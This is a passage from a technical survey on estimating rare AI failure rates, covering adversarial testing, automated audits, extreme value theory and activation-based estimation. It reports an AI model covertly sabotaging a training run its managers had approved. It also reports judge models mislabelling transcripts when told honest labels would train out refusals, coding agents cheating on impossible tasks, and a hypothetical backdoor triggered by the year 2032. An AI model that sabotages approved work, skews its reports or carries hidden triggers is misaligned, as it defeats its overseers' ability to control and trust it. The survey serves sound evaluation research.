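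The method chooses which car to make dangerous using another stand-in, a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. Situations that a human would handle easily may therefore get little extra testing, even if the car under test handles them badly. The estimate would still be correct on average, but it could be too low in most tests.

Newer simulators learn traffic and camera images from data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that this data consists almost entirely of trips that ended safely, and that the learned simulators fail systematically in dangerous situations. An adversarial search looks for exactly those situations. Comparing simulated runs with real ones can help, and *Sim2Val* (2025) combines the two to get more precise estimates from fewer real tests. However, its analysis assumes that both kinds of run come from normal use and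 covers only average performance, so it doesn't establish whether the method works for adversarial samples or tail risks.

### Automated audits of language models

The traffic model has no counterpart for the people and companies that use a language model. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario for the target model to act in, plays the users and writes the simulated tools' replies. A judge model then scores the transcript.

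*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used Petri to look for serious misconduct. In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company objects to a training run that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and openly intervened without permission in another 8. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 20 runs each. Even if the judge made no errors, a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to 14 percent in this scenario, at 95 percent confidence.

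The tail rate is a weighted average over situations, so the scenario's contribution also depends on how often it arises, which the experiment does not estimate. At a failure rate of 11 in 20, the scenario adds about half a failure per million research tasks if one task in a million resembles it, and about 550 if one in a thousand does. Lynch and colleagues say that how much a transcript should change views of deployment risk depends on how plausibly a similar set-up could arise and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, but it sabotaged the work about as often in the other eight.

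The low rates deserve as much caution as the high ones. The researchers developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models may have looked better because nobody searched for their weak points. Small changes to a scenario can also change the rate. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked nothing in 20 runs of a scenario about a misreported safety result, but it had leaked in earlier versions with a more active human go-between. Lynch and colleagues conclude that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot establish how the models rank.

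Slater and colleagues found that what the auditor reads can affect the result of an audit as much as the target does. They measured how far coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 in one pairing of auditor and target. In another pairing, giving it an unrelated codebase, which was meant to make the audit more realistic, lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the auditor probably learned more about how to set up the temptation than about that particular target. The target was the same in each comparison, so none of these scores can be the rate at which it cheats in real use.

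### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

A search for tasks that a judge flags will also find tasks that the judge flags wrongly. Suppose the database judge always raises a false alarm when a customer asks the agent to delete an old test copy. That task has a 100 percent chance of a flag. A task where the agent destroys live data one time in ten has a 9 percent chance, because the judge catches nine tenths of real losses. An optimiser that maximises flags will therefore select the harmless task, and a stronger optimiser will do so more reliably. As with heavy-tailed errors in a cost model, nearly all of the highest-scoring tasks may be there because of error. The search also gets no reward for failures that the judge misses, so it moves away from them.

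Running the same judge more times does not correct systematic errors. Lynch and colleagues gave judges transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether the model had complied. When told that a truthful "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 percent of calls. When told the opposite, it was wrong in 3 percent. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11 percent of calls under the first prompt. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the results do not rank judges in general, but they do show that a judge from another developer can catch errors that a repeat run would miss.

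Engineers therefore need to confirm the cases found by the search without relying on the judge that guided it. For the database agent, they can rerun the task in a real copy of the system and count the records. This also catches cases where the agent was reacting to an impossible tool reply written by the auditor. They should use fresh runs to measure how often the failure occurs, because a search that keeps the worst of many results also favors cases that went badly by chance. Confirmation removes false alarms, but someone still has to check a sample of the unflagged runs for failures the judge missed.

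### Converting found failures into a rate

An adversarial test gives a sound estimate of the tail rate under these conditions:

- The tester can calculate how much more often the search produces each situation than normal use does.
- The search gives every important kind of failure a reasonable chance of appearing.
- The tester fixes the search before drawing the sample that counts, and keeps every run in that sample, including the harmless ones.
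- Somebody has confirmed the failure labels, starting with those that carry the most weight.
- The agent and its surroundings behave in the test as they would in use.

The methods of Uesato et al. and Feng et al. meet the first condition because a simulator generates the situations and supplies their probabilities. An auditor that improvises a conversation does not meet it, because even if the tester could work out how likely the auditor was to write that conversation, nobody knows how likely a customer is to write it.

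Some newer methods come closer. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains models to imitate the distribution of prompts that lead to a chosen behaviour. That distribution resembles the ideal proposal from importance sampling, but it would match real use only if the method started from a realistic distribution of prompts. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the research group Transluce describes a "propensity bound", a lower bound computed with samples from a separate proposal model. The bound gives the search a usable signal even when the behaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary samples. It can help establish that a model sometimes misbehaves on a prompt, but a company still needs to know how often the prompt occurs.

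The database company can get the missing number from its logs. Suppose a search finds that the agent deletes live data when a backup script contains an outdated path. The company checks a random sample of one million customer tasks and finds 60 with such a script. It runs the agent ten times on each, and engineers confirm a loss in 180 of the 600 runs. These tasks alone then contribute 60 × 0.3 = 18 failures per million tasks, or 1.8 in 100,000. The estimate is least certain if the agent always fails on 18 of the 60 tasks and never on the rest. Even then, the 95 percent lower bound is about 1.2 in 100,000, so the company has to withdraw its claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000.

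The company could not use the same arithmetic to support the claim. If the 60 tasks had produced no losses, it would have learned only about those tasks and would still need about 300,000 clean runs on a random sample of the other tasks.

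## Extrapolating with extreme value theory

The database company's 300,000 clean tasks support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, but no stronger claim. Counting failures treats a task that nearly destroyed the database the same as one that went smoothly. Extreme value theory uses the difference between such tasks. The tester scores each outcome by how close it came to failure, fits a curve to the highest scores, and extends the curve to scores that no test has produced. Engineers use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of records.

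### Block maxima and threshold exceedances

There are two ways to choose the scores that count as extreme. With block maxima, the tester divides the data into blocks of equal size, such as 300 blocks of 1,000 tasks, and keeps only the highest score in each. The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution then gives the probability that a block's highest score is at most x:

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

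Here μ sets the location of the curve, σ sets its spread, and the shape parameter ξ sets how fast the tail decays. If the fitted curve implies a 1 percent chance that a block of 1,000 tasks contains a failure, the failure rate is about 1 in 100,000 tasks.

The other way is to keep every score above a high threshold u. This usually wastes less data, because one block may contain several of the worst outcomes. The amounts by which scores S exceed u follow, approximately, a generalized Pareto distribution, so for any x above u

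P(S > x) ≈ P(S > u) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution, but σ has a different value. If ξ is zero, the bracket becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), and each additional point of score makes an outcome rarer by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so outcomes become rarer more slowly as the score rises. If ξ is negative, no outcome can score above u − σ/ξ.

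Suppose the company scores 10,000 tasks with its cost model and 100 of them exceed u. The fitted σ is 1 point, and a catastrophic loss begins 7 points above u.

| Shape ξ | Estimated tail rate |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.006 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 13 in 100,000 |

The standard error of the estimated shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances, a formula that Zhou (2026) uses in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. With 100 exceedances and a shape near zero, the standard error is about 0.1, so a 95 percent interval around zero includes every shape in the table, even with σ held fixed. Scoring 300,000 tasks would reduce the standard error to about 0.02.

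The example also assumes that someone has used true labels to find the cost model score at which a catastrophe begins. The method is easier to apply when the score has a natural boundary, such as a time to collision of zero.

### Conditions for the limit theorems

These two distributions come from limit theorems. The basic version assumes that the scores are independent and come from one distribution. If the block maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, also approach a fixed distribution as the blocks grow, and that distribution is not a single value, then it must be a GEV distribution, as *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) explains. Under the same condition, exceedances approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises towards the highest possible score (the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem). *Accuracy estimation of neural networks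 by extreme value theory* (2025) applies this theorem to the errors of neural networks, which typically have a finite maximum and hence a negative shape parameter.

Most familiar continuous distributions meet the condition, but scores from a coarse judge, such as the five-level one that Angell and colleagues used, do not. If any answers get the top score, the maximum of a large enough block is almost always that score, so there are no higher scores to extrapolate to. Running the same 10,000 tasks 30 times each would break the independence assumption, and the tester should then keep only the most extreme score from each task.

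Neither theorem determines how high a threshold is high enough. With a low threshold there are plenty of exceedances, but the Pareto curve may not yet describe them, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. With a high one the curve fits better in principle, but the tester has few points to fit. Testers often start near the top 1 percent and use two plots. In the first, they plot the average excess over each candidate threshold v. Above a valid threshold u this should be a straight line, because for ξ below 1

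average excess over v = [σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ)

In the second method, analysts refit the curve at several thresholds and look for a range of thresholds over which its shape stays roughly constant. Both methods rely on judgement by eye.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from the AI company Anthropic, applied this idea to language models. A single harmless answer reveals little about a query, but the query's elicitation probability p is a graded measure of how close it comes to causing a failure. The researchers convert it into an elicitation score:

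ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −1.53 when p is one in 100, and 0.37 when p is one half.

They then assume that the shape ξ of the scores is zero, which is the Gumbel case. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In the tail, its logarithm should then be close to a straight line with a negative slope a:

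ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score Q that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so −ln n = aQ + b, and

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper's formula has the sign of b reversed. This is apparently a misprint, since the line before it leads to the version here. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign. Converting back with p = e^(−e^(−Q)) gives the forecast as a probability.

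Suppose a tester scores 1,000 queries. The top 1 percent reach an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 percent reach 10⁻⁴. These probabilities correspond to scores of −2.626 and −2.220, so the line through them has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, Q is −1.41 and the forecast elicitation probability for the worst query is about 0.017. With the misprinted sign, it would be 0.996.

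If the top 0.1 percent had reached only 3 × 10⁻⁵, the forecast would be about 0.003. A threefold change in one measurement therefore changes the forecast sixfold, and with 1,000 queries that measurement comes from a single query. Jones and colleagues instead fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares, which makes the forecast depend less on any one query, but ten points is still a small sample.

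The choice of scale matters even more. If the tester had drawn the line through log p instead of ψ, it would have passed through the same two points, but the forecast probability would rise a hundredfold with every tenfold increase in queries, reaching 1 for the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues justify their scale by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. They suggest that searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the scale, but the evidence for it has to come from the accuracy of the forecasts.

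Even if a score satisfies the Gumbel condition, its tail may bend. If scores follow a bell curve, a line through the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent puts the one-in-a-billion score at 7.7 standard deviations above the mean, but the true value is 6.0. That error is on the cautious side, but if the tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecast will be too low.

The tester gets a tail rate by averaging p along the fitted line, since the worst query alone doesn't give one. In the example, the average is about 1.3 in a million, or 0.3 in a million with the lower measurement. About nine tenths of the 1.3 comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, where the tester has no data and relies entirely on the fitted line.

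### How close the language model forecasts came

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to extract instructions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

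| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34 percent | 72 percent |

The simpler log-normal fit describes all the scores with one bell curve, so ordinary queries dominate it. The line did better, and its forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. However, its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. These two figures are hard to reconcile unless the other 28 percent of forecasts were off by more than three powers of ten on average. The average error fell by 0.68 powers of ten when the number of evaluation queries rose from 100 to 1,000.

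Jones and colleagues take the 34 percent of forecasts that were too low as a sign of bias, since an unbiased method should be too low half the time. The bias is larger when measured against Q, the quantity the formula estimates. Even if the tester knew Q exactly, the highest of n new scores would exceed it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the upward bias to the rank the method assigns to each point. The method plots the highest of m scores as a 1-in-(m + 1) event, but on a logarithmic scale it is usually somewhat rarer than that, so the forecast tends to be too high. A developer may welcome an error in that direction, but its size depends on the model, so it is not a dependable safety margin.

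The same line can also forecast how often queries exceed a chosen elicitation probability. These forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. For the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful output, because many small probabilities add up.

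In most of these tests, the proxy for failure was one fixed sentence for each substance, whose probability the researchers could compute in a single pass through the model. The same instructions in other words did not count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched each answer for a keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, whereas assuming that the worst query in the evaluation would remain the worst was off by a factor of 3. These probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred samples, which leaves less room for error than forecasts of tiny ones. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues propose using their elicitation probabilities, which take less, as an input to forecasts of this kind.

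Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt (standing instructions from a developer). They forecast the highest probability, across up to 90,000 system prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, half the error of the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model choose such an answer were much less accurate, with an average error of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal fit.

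None of the forecasts covers more than three powers of ten, and the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same pool, so the forecasts were not tested under a shift in inputs. A thousand test queries and a day of ChatGPT traffic are more than six powers of ten apart, twice the longest distance tested. Jones and colleagues expect that forecasting to a billion queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, because the distance is measured on a logarithmic axis, but they also report that in one application the method's overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

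### Near misses and crashes

Road safety researchers use extreme value theory to predict crashes from near misses. A junction may have hundreds of close approaches for every crash. Researchers usually score each approach by its time to collision, the number of seconds until the two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. They reverse the sign so that higher values are more dangerous and a crash is at zero.

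In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared such predictions with police records at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated the morning rush hour at each junction five times with each of two driver models, one that follows fixed rules and one learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the near misses. For the learned drivers, they made one prediction by fitting each hour separately and averaging the five results, and another by pooling the five hours into one fit. The table gives crashes per year at four of the junctions.

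| Junction | Recorded | 95 percent interval | Predicted, separate fits | Predicted, pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08 to 2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15 to 5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01 to 1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

At the fifth junction, both predictions fell inside the interval, so the separate fits succeeded at all five junctions and the pooled fits at three. With the rule-based drivers, the curves were invalid at four junctions and predicted no crashes at the other. Those drivers used default settings, and earlier studies that first adjusted them to local traffic got better results.

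This is encouraging for a method that uses no crash records, but the test is easy to pass. Three years of records contain between one and eight crashes per junction, so the intervals are wide. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have landed within all five intervals. Guessing one crash a year would have given a smaller average error than either set of predictions, although choosing that number would have required the records.

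The pooled fits also show that the last step is fragile. At junction c, the fitted curve has a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a σ of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33, so it ends about 0.2 seconds short of a collision. It implies that crashes are impossible there, but the police recorded two in three years. At junction b, the curve extends just past the point of collision, and an exceedance has about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being a crash. With the same σ but a shape of −0.25 instead of −0.28, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000.

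Counting the crashes that the learned simulator itself produced worked far worse. The counts implied no crashes a year at some junctions, 1,752 at junction c and 47,304 at junction d. The simulator's training data contain many near misses and hardly any crashes, so it presumably reproduces near misses much better than crashes. A database company that simulates its customers might have the same problem.

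Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, fitted GEV distributions to traffic that Waymo's sensors had recorded at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The recordings last 20 seconds, too short for ordinary blocks, so the researchers treated each pair of vehicles on a possible collision course as a block and kept its shortest time to collision. They let the curve depend on the vehicles' speed and acceleration. Because Waymo had removed exact places and dates, they had no crashes to compare with their predictions. They could only check near misses, which over all six sites come to:

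| Time to collision below | Predicted near misses | Observed near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 83.3 | 76 |
| 0.5 seconds | 22.4 | 15 |
| 0.2 seconds | 4.8 | 2 |

The predictions become less accurate, in relative terms, closer to zero seconds, where crashes occur, although two observed events are too few to establish a trend. A good match at 0.9 seconds is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are accurate for crashes.

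The score may also suit only some types of crash. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed such measures in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and found none valid for every type of conflict. Basic time to collision suits one car following another, but when paths cross, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next arriving is a better measure.

### A failure with a separate cause

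Extrapolation assumes that the worst outcomes are more extreme versions of the bad outcomes in the sample. But a car that leaves an empty road and hits a barrier has had no near miss with another vehicle. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, note that most near-miss models leave out curbs and barriers, even though collisions with them account for a large share of severe crashes in which a car leaves the road. A model based only on encounters between vehicles cannot predict these crashes, however well it fits its data.

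Language models can have the same problem when a rare feature of the input switches on a failure. Let ε be the share of tasks that contain such a trigger. The share of all tasks that score above ψ is then a mixture:

S(ψ) = (1 − ε) S₀(ψ) + ε S₁(ψ)

S₀ describes ordinary tasks and S₁ describes tasks with the trigger. As long as S₀ is much larger than ε, the mixture is almost equal to S₀. The second term becomes the larger one only at scores that ordinary tasks reach with probability below about ε.

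Take the outdated path in a backup script, which occurs in 60 of every million customer tasks and makes the agent lose data 30 percent of the time. Suppose ordinary tasks follow the line from the worked example. A test set of 1,000 tasks has a 94 percent chance of containing no outdated path, so the company gets the same ten points, the same line and the same forecasts:

| | Forecast from ordinary tasks | With the trigger |
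|---|---|---|
| Tail rate | 1.3 in a million | 19 in a million |
| Worst of 100,000 tasks | 0.017 | at least 0.3, almost certainly |

The tail rate is about fifteen times the forecast. The mixture still has an extreme value limit, but the trigger determines that limit, which appears only at thresholds that fewer than 60 tasks in a million exceed. The ten highest of 1,000 scores lie far below those thresholds. A different curve or a better estimate of the shape would not help, because ordinary tasks contain no information about what the agent does when it meets an outdated path.

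Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can also be too low on real prompts. They took WildChat messages labelled "toxic" and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for the other 2,050, and it was too low by a factor of about 60. A rare kind of prompt or a tail that bends upwards could cause this. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were mostly too high, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the queries.

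Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the worst outcome in the large part, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. To keep the model from becoming more predictable by becoming worse, they block changes that would raise a risk score. In a game where a small model must protect a password, 0.32 percent of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

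This training requires examples of the rare kind of prompt, so it does little to prevent leaks from a trigger that nobody has thought of. The score also covered only the first token of the reply, so training could have moved the leaks to later tokens. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model, which leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after.

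### Checks on the fit

A tester can check the fitted curve by plotting the observed extremes against those it predicts, running a goodness-of-fit test, and seeing whether the shape stays stable across thresholds. Zhou's experiment shows why one check is not enough. He had four open models complete 30,000 prompts each, scored the completions for toxicity with an automatic classifier, and asked whether models with similar average scores differ in the shape of their tails. Three apparent findings turned out to be false.

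In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter from 0.69 to 0.97, and every fitted curve passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009, so the increase in the pilot was estimation error. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 exceedances per model.

The second false finding came from the scale of the classifier's scores. The scores cannot exceed 1, and toxic completions cluster just below that limit. The fitted shapes of 0.9 to 1.2 suggested very heavy tails, and this time the goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four curves. When Zhou refitted the same completions after converting each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, the shapes fell to between −0.18 and 0.

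Two models differed clearly in shape at only one of the five thresholds Zhou tried. For one of those models, the standard deviation of the shape across thresholds was 0.17. In the database company's table, a change of that size can move the rate from 0.9 to more than 5 in 100,000, or down to zero. Someone who reports a single threshold can unintentionally pick the one that gives a convenient result. On a second kind of score, which measured how unlikely each completion was under another model, the Pareto curve failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every threshold Zhou reports.

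The most direct way to check the forecast is to make a similar one on existing data. The company can fit the line to 1,000 of its 300,000 tasks, forecast the worst of the rest, and repeat this with other subsets. This exposes a tail that bends within the data, and any trigger common enough to appear in the 300,000 tasks. However, it only tests extrapolation by a factor of about 300, and success does not establish that extrapolating by another factor of 300 will work as well.

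These checks use only scores from the sample. They cannot detect a cost model that gives low scores to the worst outcomes, because those outcomes never reach the tail that the tester examines. They also cannot detect a trigger that is missing from the sample. If none of the 300,000 tasks contains a trigger, it could still, by the rule of three, occur in up to 1 task in 100,000, and the agent might fail on every task that contains it. A company that uses the fitted curve to claim a rate of 1 in 10 million therefore has to argue on other grounds that no such trigger exists.

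## Estimating rates from a model's internals

The methods so far all rely on inputs that someone has run, so they miss any trigger that those inputs don't contain. The remaining option is to examine the network itself. If a tester can identify from its weights and activations which combination of internal conditions would cause a failure, they can try to estimate how often that combination arises without producing it.

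### A trigger set for 2032

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton describes a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model may detect other details that don't fit, such as the wrong president, and keep behaving well.

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and nobody can work backwards from the string to an input in a practical amount of time. If a model fails only on inputs with one particular hash, no practical search will find the failure. Wu and Hilton (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that its probability is still easy to estimate. The outputs of the hash function SHA-256 behave like random 256-bit strings, so each one has a probability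 of about 1 in 2^256.

For the 2032 trigger, Hilton suggests randomising the details that a tester can't predict. Suppose the model checks three details, and a randomised document passes each check 1 time in 1,000. If the checks are independent, 1 document in a billion sets off the failure. A tester who can see the three checks inside the network can estimate each pass rate separately. With 100,000 documents, each estimate has a typical error of 10 percent, and their product has an error of about 17 percent. Counting failures directly would take about 33 billion documents to reach the same precision. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* makes the same argument with three independent conditions that each hold once in a million inputs, for a rate of 1 in 10^18.

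Multiplying the pass rates is reliable only if the checks are independent. If a tenth of the documents that pass two checks also pass the third, the true rate is 100 times higher than the estimate. Testing 100,000 documents would probably not reveal this, because on average only 0.1 of them would pass any given pair of checks. The tester therefore needs a reason, based on the network's structure, to believe that the checks are independent.

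The figure of 1 in a billion also describes documents that the tester made up, while the tail rate in use could be 100 percent once 2032 arrives. The Alignment Research Center expects a rough estimate to be enough to tell hostile systems from benign ones, because it thinks catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident. However, the tester still has to choose a distribution that contains the trigger. If the trigger is the published solution to a particular cryptographic puzzle, a tester who has never heard of the puzzle has no reason to include it.

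### Rare words from small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. These models compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A "failure" occurred when a chosen target token got the highest logit. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, with most tokens drawn independently from one of eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or Spanish text.

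The researchers measured the true probabilities of tokens by running 4.3 billion inputs, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs. If a token has a probability of 1 in a million, there is a 94 percent chance that 65,000 random inputs will never produce it.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first keeps the token positions independent but samples a token more often the more it raises the target's logit on average. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. It can account for combinations of tokens, as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match. Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target.

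Wu and Hilton call the alternative activation extrapolation. Their main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works on the activations just before the model computes its logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these activations, each of which is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Shift and rescale them so that every direction has the same spread and no two directions are correlated. This is called whitening.
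3. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that would make the model output the target. Its direction is, roughly, the easiest route to the failure.
4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations, and calculate the share that would produce the target.

If S is the set of activations that produce the target, the estimate is

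estimate = (number of pairs i, j with a_i + b_j in S) / n²

For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's and count those inside the interval without checking all 4.3 billion pairs.

Suppose a token appears only when a and b are both unusual, and each is unusual in 1 run in 10,000. If they are independent, the token has a probability of 1 in 100 million. In 65,536 runs, an average of about 6.6 have an unusual a and 6.6 have an unusual b, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 produce the token, which matches the true rate. Pairing doesn't help if the token depends on a alone, because new combinations then add no information.

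Whitening removes correlation, but the two parts can still depend on each other. If an unusual value of *a* makes an unusual value of *b* ten times as likely, QLD's estimate is a tenth of the true value. Wu and Hilton found that with many more runs QLD improved but levelled off while still less accurate than importance sampling, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

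They also report the squared error of each method in the logarithm of the probability. Converted to typical multiplicative errors, the averages over the eight input sources are:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 times | 14 times | 14 times |
| QLD | 7 times | 9 times | 9 times |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4 times | 6 times | 7 times |
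| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 6 times | 6 times | 5 times |

The constant guess is used as the baseline in place of plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero. All three methods beat it, and both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD. The token-by-token method loses its advantage in the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

A real tester should expect larger errors than these. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c for each method and input source using the true probabilities of other tokens. A company testing its agent would not have those true probabilities.

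### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without this adjustment. The importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated those tokens' probability as zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated most probabilities, especially the smallest.

Splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. Their own method, GA-AMLS, applies it to activations instead of text. It starts with 2,000 whitened activations and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It keeps roughly the top 40 percent, copies them to restore the population, and moves the copies through 900 small random steps without letting their scores fall below the cutoff for that top group. It repeats this until the target's logit is highest, then multiplies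 the shares that survived each round to estimate the probability. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

The random steps require a formula for how common each activation is. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and treat the whitened directions as independent. The method therefore estimates the target's probability under this fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability on real inputs. Some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

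As in extreme value theory, the assumed tail can determine the estimate. With hexadecimal inputs, a normal distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 target tokens. The default Student-t distribution gave estimates that low for one token, and distributions with still heavier tails did so for none. The choice of distribution made much less difference with two other input sources. The random steps seemed to explore well enough even in runs that gave very low estimates, so longer runs would probably not help.

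### Scoring a rare-probability estimate

To compare these methods, researchers need a score for how far an estimate is from the truth. Squared error is unsuitable, because an estimate of zero for an event with a probability of 1 in a billion gets a nearly perfect score. Wu and Hilton mainly use the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This penalty depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an estimate that is ten times too low gets the same penalty at any probability. However, the penalty is infinite when q is zero.

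Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, can be pictured as a toll for travelling from the true probability to the estimate. The toll at each point t on the way is the distance from the truth multiplied by a weight, and the weight is larger near zero. An underestimate travels towards zero, so it can cost more than an overestimate by the same factor. The formula is

B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q

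α controls how steeply the weight rises near zero, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. To average over many targets, the researchers multiply each loss by p^(α − 2 − γ). Rare and common targets count about equally when γ is 0, while a target ten times rarer counts ten times as much when γ is 1.

If ε is small enough to ignore, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 treats errors in both directions equally:

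| Error in the estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The rule is also proper, meaning that a tester who is unsure of p gets the best expected score by reporting an honest average of the possible values rather than an exaggerated estimate.

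The average losses in the experiment were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| QLD, α = 1.5 | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Importance sampling, token by token, α = 1.5 | 225 | 443 | 707 |
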